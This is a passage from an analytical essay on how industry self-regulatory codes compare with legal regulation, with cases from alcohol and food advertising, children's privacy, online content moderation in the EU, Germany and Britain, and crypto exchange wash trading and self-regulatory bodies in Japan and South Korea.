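Alcohol companies cite their codes when they argue against regulation. *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?*, a systematic review of their lobbying, found strong evidence against the claim that self-regulation works better than law. Even so, the codes helped the industry in Brazil win exemptions from legal restrictions for many beers and wines. The United States has no restriction on alcohol advertising comparable to its cigarette ban, though constitutional protection for commercial speech, which has grown since the 1970s, probably helped the industry at least as much as the codes.

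### Food advertising and children

In 2006 a group of large American food companies promised to advertise only healthier products, or none, to children under 12. Each company wrote its own definition of "healthier", much as members of Responsible Care set their own pollution targets. Dale Kunkel and two colleagues compared 625 food advertisements shown during children's programmes in 2007 with 354 shown in 2013. They found no significant improvement in nutritional quality. In 2013, 80.5% of the foods were still in the poorest category. The companies adopted common nutrition standards only at the end of that year, so the results reflect the looser definitions that each company had written for itself.

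A 2013 review by Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein found that industry-sponsored reports showed high adherence to pledges to limit food advertising to children, while independent studies showed little change in the advertising children saw. Both findings can be correct, because a company can keep a promise not to advertise during children's programmes and still reach millions of children during family programmes in the evening.

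Weak enforcement seems normal for health-related codes. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention*, a 2024 review, covers evaluations of 27 self-regulatory schemes in richer countries, including 17 on food and nine on alcohol. All were voluntary. Five had no monitoring or enforcement, and five had some monitoring but no enforcement. Seven had enforcement powers but either did not use them or did very little, such as asking for an advertisement to be removed. Many of the studies gave no details, so enforcement could be stronger or weaker than these counts suggest.

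In 2017, Britain's CAP barred advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar from non-broadcast media where children were more than a quarter of the audience. Parliament passed much stricter rules in 2022, which took effect on January 5, 2026, after several delays. They ban paid online advertisements for identifiable "less healthy" products and keep advertisements for these products off television and on-demand services between 5:30am and 9pm. Businesses with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, and larger companies may still advertise a brand without showing a specific less healthy product.

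The brand exemption shows how much can depend on drafting. Ministers had always intended it, but CAP received legal advice that the act did not clearly provide it, and the government had to legislate again. The ASA now administers the restrictions under arrangements that Ofcom approved. Parliament thus kept the industry's regulator and set stricter limits alongside the industry's own rules, which still apply.

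### What complaint numbers measure

Australia's alcohol industry cited the low number of complaints under its code as evidence that the public was not worried about alcohol marketing and children. In 2012 two health organisations set up a rival complaints board. *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation* reports that the rival board received more than twice as many complaints in its first year and upheld 68% of them, compared with 7% for the industry's scheme. Campaigners ran the rival board and applied their own code, so the higher share of upheld complaints partly reflects stricter rules. The larger number of complaints is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that many people had objections they had not taken to the industry.

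Complaint counts can also easily miss misleading online advertisements, because an online advertisement may reach a few thousand people and then disappear, whereas millions see the same television advertisement. Among advertisements that drew complaints in 2025, Britain's ASA received about four complaints for each television advertisement but only slightly more than one for each online advertisement.

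The ASA's checks found both good and bad compliance. In a sample of posts by 390 British influencers, people whom companies pay to promote products on social media, only 57% of advertisements were properly labelled, compared with 35% in 2021 for Instagram alone. About 96% of nearly 6,000 paid online alcohol advertisements appeared to follow the British rules. An AI model screened those advertisements and ASA staff reviewed the ones it flagged, but the check left out posts on brands' own accounts. After the ASA ruled against several airlines, a check of 140,000 advertisements found only five breaches.

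A low complaint count can therefore reflect either good conduct or poor detection. Checking a sample of advertisements is a much better test, ideally done by someone other than the body being assessed. The airline result also suggests that advertisers obey a clear rule when they are few in number and know that someone is checking.

### Children's privacy

The American advertising industry set up the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) in 1974, and by 1997 CARU had guidelines on collecting children's personal information online. CARU asked websites to explain what they collected and to make reasonable efforts to get a parent's permission. Few websites did both. In 1998 the FTC surveyed 212 children's sites and found that 89% collected personal information, but only 54% disclosed anything about their practices and fewer than 10% gave parents any control.

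The FTC asked Congress for a law, and within months Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The act turned the main ideas in CARU's guidelines into legal duties for sites that collect information from children under 13. By 2025 a breach could carry a penalty of up to $53,088. This is a clear case of codification without enforcement, in which the private code failed to change most companies' behaviour but gave legislators a basis for the law.

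COPPA also gave private codes a continuing role through "safe harbour" programmes. An industry group can submit its own guidelines to the FTC, which approves them if they protect children at least as well as the federal rules and include independent checks and discipline for companies that break them. A company that follows an approved programme counts as complying with the law. The FTC approved the first programme, CARU's, in 2001.

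These programmes compete for members and are paid by the companies they review, so they have a reason to be lenient. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which ran one of them, of skipping more than 1,000 annual checks on companies that displayed its privacy seals. Aristotle, another operator, lost its place on the approved list in 2021 after the FTC questioned how well it monitored its members. The FTC tightened its rules in 2025, requiring programmes to publish lists of their members.

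CARU still applies its own guidelines as well as the law. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard Monthly Update January 2026* (2026) describes a joint inquiry by CARU and NAD into a "smart" baby monitor. CARU found that the company had not violated the guidelines and that COPPA did not apply. NAD recommended some changes to the advertising.

### The broadcasters' code

From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters, a trade association, ran a code for American television stations. It covered programme content and limited how many minutes of advertising a station could show each hour. A station that broke the code could lose the right to display a seal of approval.

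Viewers presumably liked having fewer advertisements, but the limits also restricted the supply of advertising time, which tends to raise its price. In 1979 the Justice Department sued under antitrust law, challenging both the time limits and a rule that a commercial shorter than a minute could normally promote only one product. Under that rule, a company that wanted to advertise its soap and its shampoo in the same 30 seconds had to buy more time. In 1982 a federal judge ruled the one-product rule illegal and left the time limits for a trial. The association settled, and by early 1983 it had abandoned the whole code, including its programme standards, which the lawsuit had not challenged.

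Antitrust law therefore threatens self-regulation most where competitors agree to sell less of something, even if the public would benefit. Antitrust risk probably also helps explain why NAD refers cases to the FTC instead of organising a media boycott like the British one. Congress can remove that risk, as it did for securities dealers in 1938, but the tobacco companies' request in 1969 shows why Congress might prefer to write the rule itself.

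Congress eventually passed legal limits on advertising in children's programmes, similar to those in the broadcasters' code. The broadcasters' association had set its limits at 9.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. In 1974 the Federal Communications Commission relied on those limits instead of imposing its own, but by 1984 it had dropped its guidelines and the code no longer existed. The Children's Television Act of 1990 set the legal limits at 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays.

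## Online content moderation

Social media companies have written rules for what billions of people may post, whereas the broadcasters' code covered a few hundred television stations. Each large platform has its own definitions of harassment, hate speech and incitement, and pays thousands of people to apply them. *Platform Governance* (Gorwa, 2021) describes this as a complex system of private regulation. A company can change its rules overnight, and for years a user who lost an account could do little except ask the company to reconsider.

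The law left plenty of room for such rules. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and over posts they remove in good faith. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 offers less protection. A company that hosts users' posts isn't liable for illegal ones until it knows about them, but it must then remove them quickly. The directive did not define "quickly" or describe how companies should handle complaints, and European governments first tried to settle both questions through voluntary promises from companies.

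### The hate speech code

On May 31, 2016, Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube agreed on a code of conduct with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The three-page code banned nothing new, because EU countries had already made it a crime to publicly incite violence or hatred against people over characteristics such as race or religion. The companies' main commitment was to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove any they found.

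Eight more companies joined the code over the years, and the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) put the members' combined share of the relevant European market at 96%. The code had no penalties, so the only pressure on members came from publicity and the possibility of a law. IAPP's *Monitoring report finds tech companies responding to flagged content* quotes the responsible commissioner, Věra Jourová, as saying in 2019 that good results did not mean the companies were "off the hook".

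To test the companies, the Commission relied on outside organisations, mostly groups that campaign against racism and other forms of hatred. The European Commission (2016) reported that in the first round, 12 groups in nine countries sent 600 reports over six weeks. A group first reported a post as an ordinary user. If the company ignored the report, the group could try again through a channel for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports a platform treats as especially reliable. By the seventh round, 36 organisations were sending 3,634 reports from 21 countries. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) compares the companies' removal rates over all seven rounds:

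| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed, all companies | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% | 28% | 49% | 19% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% | 67% | 66% | 37% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% | 80% | 75% | 46% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 85% | 44% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% | 88% | 80% | 36% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% | 70% | 59% | 50% |
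| November 2022 | 64% | 64% | 69% | 90% | 45% |

The companies improved fast, even though the code had no penalties. The later decline is harder to explain. The pandemic disrupted moderators' work from early 2020. In December 2020 the Commission proposed a binding law, the Digital Services Act, so companies that had hoped to forestall a law had less reason to follow the code. The timing of the decline fits this explanation, but YouTube's removal rate doesn't, because it jumped to 90% shortly before the law passed. Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter can't explain the 2022 results, because the test ended five months before it.

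Even in 2022, every platform with enough reports to assess met the 24-hour target, because the target required only a majority. Twitter met it with 54%. Pingen reports that the Commission had already concluded, after the weaker 2021 results, that the subject needed more binding rules.

### What the test missed

The Commission told the companies the broad period of each test but not the exact dates, though a sudden burst of reports from the same groups would have revealed when it had started. "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test, according to one participant quoted in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025). From 2018 several groups ran their own tests at other times, and with few exceptions platforms removed a smaller share of posts within 24 hours than in the official tests. In a continuous test in 2023 and 2024,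 with between 1,700 and 7,200 reports for each platform, most companies fell well short of their promises.

The official averages also hid differences in removal rates depending on who reported the post. In 2022 the removal rate was 25 percentage points higher for reports from trusted flaggers than for reports through the channels open to everyone. The gap is hard to attribute to easier cases, because the groups often used the trusted channel for posts that a company had already left up once. Results also varied by country. In one of the unofficial tests, platforms assessed 98% of reported posts in Estonia and Slovakia but 2% in Romania.

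Nobody measured how many lawful posts the companies removed by mistake. The groups reported only posts they considered illegal, so a company that deleted everything anyone complained about would have scored 100%. The removal rate therefore has no obviously correct value. In 2022, Facebook disagreed with the groups about 15.5% of the posts they reported to it. When the average removal rate was 71%, the Commission took it as a sign that platforms were respecting free expression, according to Agence Europe's *Electronic platforms remove 71% of flagged content for exacerbating hate online*. Appeals to Facebook give a rough idea of the errors. In the first three months of 2019, it received 1.1 million appeals against hate speech decisions and restored 130,000 posts, about 12% of those appealed.

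### Germany's task force

The Commission based its test partly on one Germany was already running. In 2015, as large numbers of refugees arrived and racist posts multiplied, the justice minister, Heiko Maas, formed a task force with Facebook, Google and Twitter. That December it published a five-page paper in which the companies promised to apply German law, remove illegal posts within 24 hours of a report, and make reporting easier. Gorwa notes in *The Politics of Platform Regulation* that the companies never signed the paper and that it contained no penalties.

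The government paid jugendschutz.net, a youth protection organisation, to check. Its staff searched for posts that broke German criminal law and reported them from accounts that nobody could link to the organisation. If a post was still up after a week, they reported it again under their own name, and finally by email to a contact at the company. The results appear in *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2017):

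| Illegal posts removed | After an ordinary user's report, summer 2016 | After an ordinary user's report, early 2017 | After all reports, early 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 46% | 39% | 93% |
| YouTube | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Twitter | 1% | 1% | 100% |

Gorwa calls the method crude, and with 180 illegal posts per platform in 2017, Facebook's seven-point fall could easily be chance, but the differences between companies are far too large for that. YouTube's improvement shows that a platform could get good at handling ordinary users' reports within months if it chose to. Twitter removed 1% of the posts in the 2017 test at first and eventually removed them all, so a disagreement about German law probably doesn't explain its low initial rate. It seems to have acted on reports only when it knew who was making them.

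After the 2016 test, Maas wrote to Facebook that its results fell short of the agreement and threatened to push for European rules. Gorwa found no sign that he sent similar letters to Google or Twitter, which had done worse. YouTube then improved greatly and Facebook didn't, so a direct threat from a minister was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement.

### The Network Enforcement Act

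Maas presented a bill in March 2017, and the German parliament passed it on June 30. The text introduced in parliament, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), cites the 39%, 90% and 1% figures as evidence that voluntary promises had not worked. German politicians also had other reasons to act. Donald Trump's election had made them nervous about false news, and the governing parties were losing votes to the far right before Germany's own election.

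The Network Enforcement Act applied to social networks with at least two million users in Germany. They had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal posts generally within seven days, and publish regular reports. A company could be fined up to €50 million for failing to maintain a proper complaints procedure. Civil servants built the law on the task force's framework, so this is a fairly clear case of codification. Failure under the voluntary scheme helped cause it. The law was stricter than the scheme, since the companies' detailed commitment had covered most reports but not all.

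Enforcement proved difficult. The bill's drafters expected about 500 penalty proceedings a year over complaint handling, but fines were rare. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) explains that Germany's first fine, €2 million against Facebook in 2019, was for underreporting complaints. In 2022 the authorities fined the messaging service Telegram a total of €5.125 million. A court in Bonn overturned those fines because they named the wrong Telegram company, according to heise online's *Wrong recipient*.

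The companies' reports were not much help either. For the first reporting period, Digiday reported 264,000 complaints to Twitter, 215,000 to YouTube and just 1,704 to Facebook, which had put its complaint form under the act in a separate place that few users found. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* concludes that such reports contained too little information to guide improvements to the law. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* (2021) argues that the act did little to reduce how much hate speech people saw. The Digital Services Act has since displaced most of the earlier act.

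### The disinformation code

Illegal hate speech is a crime that courts can define, but disinformation (falsehoods spread to deceive or to profit) is mostly legal. Governments therefore can't simply order companies to delete it. In October 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations instead signed an EU code of practice. They promised to cut advertising income for sites that spread disinformation, label political advertisements, act against fake accounts, and help users and researchers.

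A panel of media organisations, academics and fact-checkers that had reviewed the draft said it contained "no clear and meaningful commitments". The Commission's 2020 assessment was more favourable but found much the same problem. The companies had no common definitions or measures of success, and nobody could verify most of what they reported.

The 2022 revision had 34 signatories and was far more detailed, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The large platforms agreed to report twice a year. But each signatory still chose which commitments to accept, and Twitter, under Musk, left the code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, replied that "you can run but you can't hide", because legal duties under the Digital Services Act would begin that August.

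Other companies withdrew from parts of the code. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, although the code envisaged them. Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group, found that the large platforms had accepted about 30% fewer measures than in 2022. They made these cuts just before the code acquired legal weight on July 1, 2025.

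### A voluntary code inside a law

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in October 2022, made much of the hate speech code compulsory. Platforms must offer an easy way to report illegal content, decide on reports promptly, and give reasons to users whose posts they remove. The act sets no general deadline, but its preamble cites the 24-hour review in the 2016 code as a benchmark. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they create, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine these companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

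The Commission and a board of national regulators can endorse an industry code under the act, as they did with revised versions of the hate speech code in January 2025 and the disinformation code a month later. Nobody has to sign. If a very large platform does, its auditors check whether it keeps its commitments, and the Commission uses the code as a benchmark for judging whether the platform has done enough about its risks. Refusing to join without a proper explanation may count against a company, but signing doesn't prove that it obeys the law. (The EU's code of practice for AI models has a related role.)

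Breaking such a code is not an offence in itself. Suppose a platform promises to review most hate speech reports within 24 hours but reviews only 30% in that time. Its auditor would record the failure, but to impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the platform had broken a duty in the act, such as the duty to reduce risks. A platform that never signed has the same duty and would need to show that its own methods work.

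This gives the codes a backstop they lacked before. It may also discourage companies from making ambitious promises, because auditors check only the commitments a company has accepted. Google and others may have cut their commitments partly for this reason, though the political change in Washington that winter is at least as likely an explanation.

The first test under the revised hate speech code ran in November and December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), platforms together reviewed 57.7% of 3,356 reports within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the posts. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns against comparing these figures with earlier rounds because the method changed. All the tested platforms except X (formerly Twitter) also disputed a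 significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because the groups reporting the posts had used the wrong channel.

Ordinary users who report illegal content still seem to fare badly. Monitoring by digiQ, a Slovak organisation, found that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess content they reported in 2025. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of it online, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. TikTok would therefore perform very well against a target that measured only speed.

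### Enforcement through 2026

The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began. It fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue "verified" badges, keeping a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers. The Commission later fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, and in July 2026 it imposed its largest penalty under the act up to then, fining AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

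Under European digital law, a regulator can oversee a company's changes after fining it. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes the plan that the Commission accepted from Temu in October. The company must examine whether its recommendations help to spread illegal goods, measure whether its remedies work, and produce an interim assessment within four months. No voluntary code on content gave a regulator that much control over what happened after a failure.

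None of these three fines was for hate speech or disinformation. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, finds that children's safety and addictive design dominated enforcement in that period. The Commission has been more cautious about speech, perhaps because violations involving badly designed reporting forms or dangerous toys are easier to prove and less controversial to punish.

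The European Commission has made some progress on complaints, the subject of the original codes. In November 2026 it accepted commitments from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The companies also promised user-friendly reporting in Germany in 2015, but this time the Commission can make the promise binding and fine Meta for breaking it.

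Two other cases were still open in early December. The European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding in November that TikTok was in breach. On December 3 it made a similar finding against Meta over scam advertisements, some of which use AI to impersonate public figures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta identified the risk, but that the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments. A company's legal duty to assess its own risks can evidently become a routine exercise, much like Responsible Care's yearly self-assessments. The Commission opened the Meta investigation in April 2024, so even a preliminary finding took more than two and a half years.

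### Britain's codes

British ministers also started by asking for cooperation. In 2018 Matt Hancock, then the culture secretary, invited 14 technology companies to talks. He said that only four came and that this made him more determined to legislate. The Online Safety Act followed in 2023.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice and submits them to Parliament. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the corresponding legal duties. A company may use other methods but must then record how they meet the duties. The first duties, on illegal content, took effect in March 2025, and duties to protect children followed in July. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

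Ofcom consults companies and bases many measures in its codes on what large services already do, so some industry practice becomes law. That makes the codes workable, but it can also limit what the law requires to what companies already do. Campaigners have objected that a company can follow every measure in a code, ignore an obvious danger the code omits, and still be safe from punishment.

Ofcom's early fines mostly fell on smaller sites. It fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring information requests, and a pornography company £1 million that December for inadequate age checks. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in the United States. Like Telegram's case in Germany, this shows how hard it is to fine a company that has no office in the country.

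### Shared fingerprints

Terrorist propaganda gave platforms a better reason to cooperate. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share digital fingerprints, or hashes, of terrorist images and videos, and in 2017 they set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. If one company finds an execution video, it adds the video's hash to a common database, and the others can look for matches without receiving the video. Each company decides what to do about a match.

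The system works best against near-identical copies. In March 2019 a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Users uploaded hundreds of thousands of copies within hours, many edited in ways that changed the fingerprint. According to Gorwa, the governments of New Zealand and France then persuaded the companies to turn their informal partnership into a permanent organisation with its own staff. Australia, by contrast, passed a criminal law within weeks.

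Platforms lose little by sharing fingerprints, and each saves work, much like the nuclear utilities that share lessons through INPO. That probably explains why the database has lasted without penalties. But outsiders can't inspect most of its contents, so if a company wrongly labels a news report or evidence of a war crime, the mistake may spread to other platforms. A 2021 EU regulation required companies to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, but did not require them to use the shared database.

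### The Oversight Board and Meta's reversal

Meta went further than its competitors in accepting outside review. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, consists of lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta funds the board through a trust from which the company can't freely withdraw money. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's policy recommendations. The board decides a few dozen cases a year, chosen from a vast number of appeals.

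The board has had some influence. In 2021 it agreed that Facebook could suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol but objected to making the suspension indefinite, which the company's rules did not provide for. Facebook changed the penalty to two years and published rules for similar cases. The company could still ignore the board on the larger question of what those rules should be.

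On January 7, 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. It also stopped scanning automatically for less serious violations and relaxed its worldwide rules on hateful conduct, allowing, for example, some claims that gay or transgender people are mentally ill. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point". The Oversight Board learned of the changes too late to affect them. In April it criticised Meta for announcing them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", but could only recommend that the company assess their effects.

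Meta had a serious argument for the change. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. It later reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half and that most kinds of harmful content had become no more common, though bullying and violent material increased slightly. These figures are Meta's own. But even if the new rules are better, the episode shows how little a voluntary rule binds the company that wrote it. Years of policies, outside partnerships and a board with a nine-figure budget did not slow the decision. Meta said it had no immediate plans to end fact-checking in the EU, where doing so might have raised legal questions.

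### The free-speech objection

In most democracies a government that wants to suppress speech needs a law, and courts can strike it down. The government can avoid this by pressuring a platform. If a minister threatens to regulate and the company deletes more posts, the user can't easily challenge the state, which ordered nothing, or the company, which may enforce its own rules. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, warned in 2018 that codes of this kind invite "censorship creep", as governments extend them from terrorism and hate speech to other speech they dislike. Under the EU hate speech code, companies checked reports against their own rules first and national law only where necessary, so they could remove a legal post while honouring a promise to remove illegal ones.

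Penalties can make companies even more cautious. Bitkom, a German industry association, predicted that the Network Enforcement Act would cause a "deletion orgy", because companies could be fined for leaving up too much but not for removing too much. In the first reports, Twitter had removed 11% of the posts that users complained about, Facebook 21% and YouTube 27%, which doesn't look like a deletion orgy. But these rates are only weak evidence against excessive removal, because many complaints may have been baseless and nobody independent checked whether the removed posts were illegal.

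Defenders of regulation reply that platforms already delete millions of posts under private rules, and that a statute can give users rights against both the company and the state. German authorities needed a court ruling before they could base a fine on the illegality of a particular post. Under the Digital Services Act, users can demand reasons, appeal within the company, and take the dispute to an independent body. This reply seems to meet the objection fairly well for illegal content. The objection even becomes an argument for legislation, because courts find it hardest to review the informal threat behind a voluntary code.

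The reply is weaker for disinformation. The act requires very large platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse". That phrase could cover a great deal of lawful speech, and a company unsure how much it must do may suppress too much. The US government has adopted a much harsher version of this criticism. In December 2025 it barred Breton and four campaigners from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor. Two of the four lead HateAid, a German group that helped test the platforms under the hate speech code in 2022.

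## Crypto trading platforms

A crypto exchange is a website or app where people trade digital tokens such as bitcoin. The company that runs it usually matches buyers with sellers, holds customers' tokens and cash between trades, and decides which tokens to list. Stock markets divide this work among exchanges, brokers, custodians and clearinghouses, which can catch one another's mistakes.

A company that does all of these jobs has several ways to profit at its customers' expense. It earns a fee on every trade, so it gains from listing a popular token even if the token is worthless, and it gains more if it bought some beforehand. If it also trades on its own platform, it can see customers' orders before placing its own. It can lend or spend the tokens in its care, and customers won't notice, because the balance they see is only an entry in the company's records.

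Until recently, few of these companies faced binding rules on such conduct. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates that regulated exchanges handled less than 3% of spot trading (trading for immediate delivery) as late as mid-2022.

### Looking for fake trades

The old NYSE banned wash trading, meaning fictitious trades with oneself, but many crypto exchanges had a reason to do it. The website CoinMarketCap ranked exchanges almost exactly by the volume they reported, and many customers found an exchange through its list. Cong and colleagues estimate that an exchange could climb at least 25 places by faking 70% of its volume. Some exchanges encouraged their customers to inflate volume for them. Fcoin, for example, rewarded people with its own tokens for trading more.

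Outsiders can't see who is behind a trade on these exchanges, so the study looked for statistical traces in about 448 million trades on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges (Bitstamp, Coinbase and Gemini) held a New York State crypto licence. The study treated the other 26 as unregulated and applied three tests to the sizes of trades:

- First digits. In many natural sets of numbers, the chance that a number begins with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), a pattern known as Benford's law. About 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. On Coinbase, 32.75% of bitcoin trades began with 1. A crude program that picks sizes evenly between 0 and 1 bitcoin would produce each digit about 11% of the time.
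- Round sizes. People like round numbers. On Bitstamp, 16.42% of trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin were for exactly 0.02, while no unrounded size in that range exceeded 2.54%. Programs that generate fake trades usually don't imitate this habit.
- Large trades. In established markets, the share of trades larger than *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x* raised to the power −α, where α is between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, trades above 20 bitcoins are about 35% as common as trades above 10.

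The licensed exchanges passed every test. The study estimated fake trading on other exchanges by using the licensed exchanges' ratio of round to unrounded trades as a benchmark. Suppose 30% of genuine volume comes from round trades, and an exchange reports 1,000 in volume, only 100 of it round. The benchmark implies about 233 of genuine unrounded volume, so the other 667 of unrounded volume looks fake. In an earlier draft, Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) also made a more cautious estimate from first digits alone.

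| | Exchanges | Share of tests failed | Fake volume, estimated from round sizes | Fake volume, estimated from first digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed in New York | 3 | 0% | Under 5% | 3.1% |
| Unlicensed, more web traffic | 10 | 20.6% | 53.4% | 12.9% |
| Unlicensed, less web traffic | 16 | 61.8% | 81.7% | 18.5% |

For the unlicensed exchanges, the estimates of fake trading are 77.5% from round sizes and 16.3% from first digits. The higher figure could be too high if honest automated traders, who also use unrounded sizes, prefer unlicensed exchanges. The study's main evidence against this is that the unrounded trades on many of these exchanges also break the other two patterns, which honest automated traders should follow. The lower figure misses any fake trades that happen to have a natural mix of first digits. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, but even the lower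 one is about five times the figure for licensed exchanges.

It is harder to say how much of the difference is due to regulation, because honest companies may be more willing to apply for a strict licence, and the study did not follow exchanges from before they were licensed to after. Older unlicensed exchanges also faked less than newer ones, which suggests that concern for their reputation restrained some of them. Licensing one subsidiary evidently did not reform the whole company at Huobi or OKEx. Both had licensed subsidiaries in Japan and failed only one or two tests each, but more than half of their volume still looked fake.

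Without any new law, CoinMarketCap and its competitor CoinGecko later stopped ranking exchanges by volume alone, which reduced the reward for faking volume. Fake trading may still be a problem. *Detecting Unusual Trading Patterns on Cryptocurrency Exchanges by Means of Complexity Measures* (Zwydak, Wątorek and colleagues, 2026) examined trading on four exchanges between April and June 2025. On one of them, Bitget, the number of bitcoin and ether trades rose sharply after mid-May without a proportional rise in volume or price movements. This is consistent with artificial activity but doesn't prove it.

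### Japan's certified association

Japan regulated crypto exchanges earlier than most countries because of the collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company that had been the world's largest bitcoin exchange. Mt. Gox went bankrupt in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of customers' bitcoins. From April 2017, exchanges had to register with the Financial Services Agency (FSA), which approved the first eleven that September, according to Finance Magnates' *Japanese Self-Regulatory Crypto Association Seeks Official Recognition*.

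In January 2018 thieves took tokens worth about $530 million from Coincheck, an exchange that the law allowed to keep operating while its registration application was pending. Coincheck had stored the tokens in a "hot wallet", which is connected to the internet. Two rival trade associations had been unable to agree on a common self-regulatory body before the theft, but within months of it the 16 registered exchanges had founded one, the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association (JVCEA).

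Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) examined the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association before certifying it on October 24, 2018. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Financial Services Agency Accredits the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association* (2018) reports that the association's first rules took effect the same day and that the FSA would continue its own inspections. The association sets rules on protecting customers' assets, preventing money laundering and running an exchange, and it monitors and audits its members. Unlike the early NYSE, it therefore had a government supervisor and a statute already in place when its rules took effect.

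Some of the association's rules became law in stricter form. It let members keep up to 20% of customers' tokens in hot wallets. Since May 2020 the legal limit has been 5%, and an exchange must hold matching tokens of its own to cover that portion. The association also let customers trade with up to four times their deposits, and the law reduced this to twice.

The association was slower at other work. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that the FSA had sharply criticised it for delays in writing rules against money laundering and for poor communication among its directors, staff and members. The association also reviewed every token members wanted to list, and applications piled up for months. In March 2022 it published a "green list" of 18 established tokens that members could offer without a full review. NERC had similar delays under its own supervisor.

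Supervision has not ended thefts. In May 2024 thieves took bitcoin worth about $300 million from DMM Bitcoin, a registered exchange and member of the association. DMM's parent group covered customers' losses, and the exchange later closed. The FSA found serious weaknesses in how the company managed its systems and wallets. Neither the FSA nor the association had corrected these weaknesses before the theft.

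### South Korea's joint delistings

South Korea's exchanges organised after a different kind of failure, the collapse of TerraUSD in May 2022. TerraUSD was a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady value, in this case one dollar. It lacked an adequate dollar reserve and relied on trading with a companion token, Luna, which collapsed with it. The collapse wiped out about $40 billion. The Korean authorities held exchanges partly responsible and urged them to prepare a joint response to such crises (The Korea Times, 2022).

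That June, South Korea's five main exchanges founded the Digital Asset Exchange Alliance (DAXA). They promised to set common rules for listing and removing tokens and to cooperate with the National Assembly on a planned law. Almost all crypto trading in Korean won took place on these exchanges, so a token that all five dropped lost most of its Korean market.

DAXA members used this power in November 2022 against WEMIX, a token issued by the games company Wemade. Kang, in *Wemade WEMIX 'Delisted' from 5 Major Exchanges*, reports that far more of the token was in circulation than Wemade had told the exchanges. A court refused to block the delisting, and trading stopped on December 8. Ten weeks later Coinone, one of the five exchanges, listed WEMIX again. This was free riding, because Coinone could now collect the trading fees that the other four had given up.

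Wemade accused the exchanges of collusion. DAXA replied that each member had reached the same conclusion, and in early 2023 it began preparing common delisting standards. Bloomingbit reports that DAXA later insisted it "does not interfere" in members' decisions about which tokens to offer. This position protects DAXA against a claim that competitors are organising a boycott, but it also prevents DAXA from punishing a member for deciding differently from the others. In 2025, after a theft that Wemade was slow to disclose, DAXA announced a second delisting of Wemade's token, WEMIX, for June 2. The token's price fell by 60% (Gitonga, 2025, *WEMIX token plunges as top South Korean exchanges confirm second delisting*).

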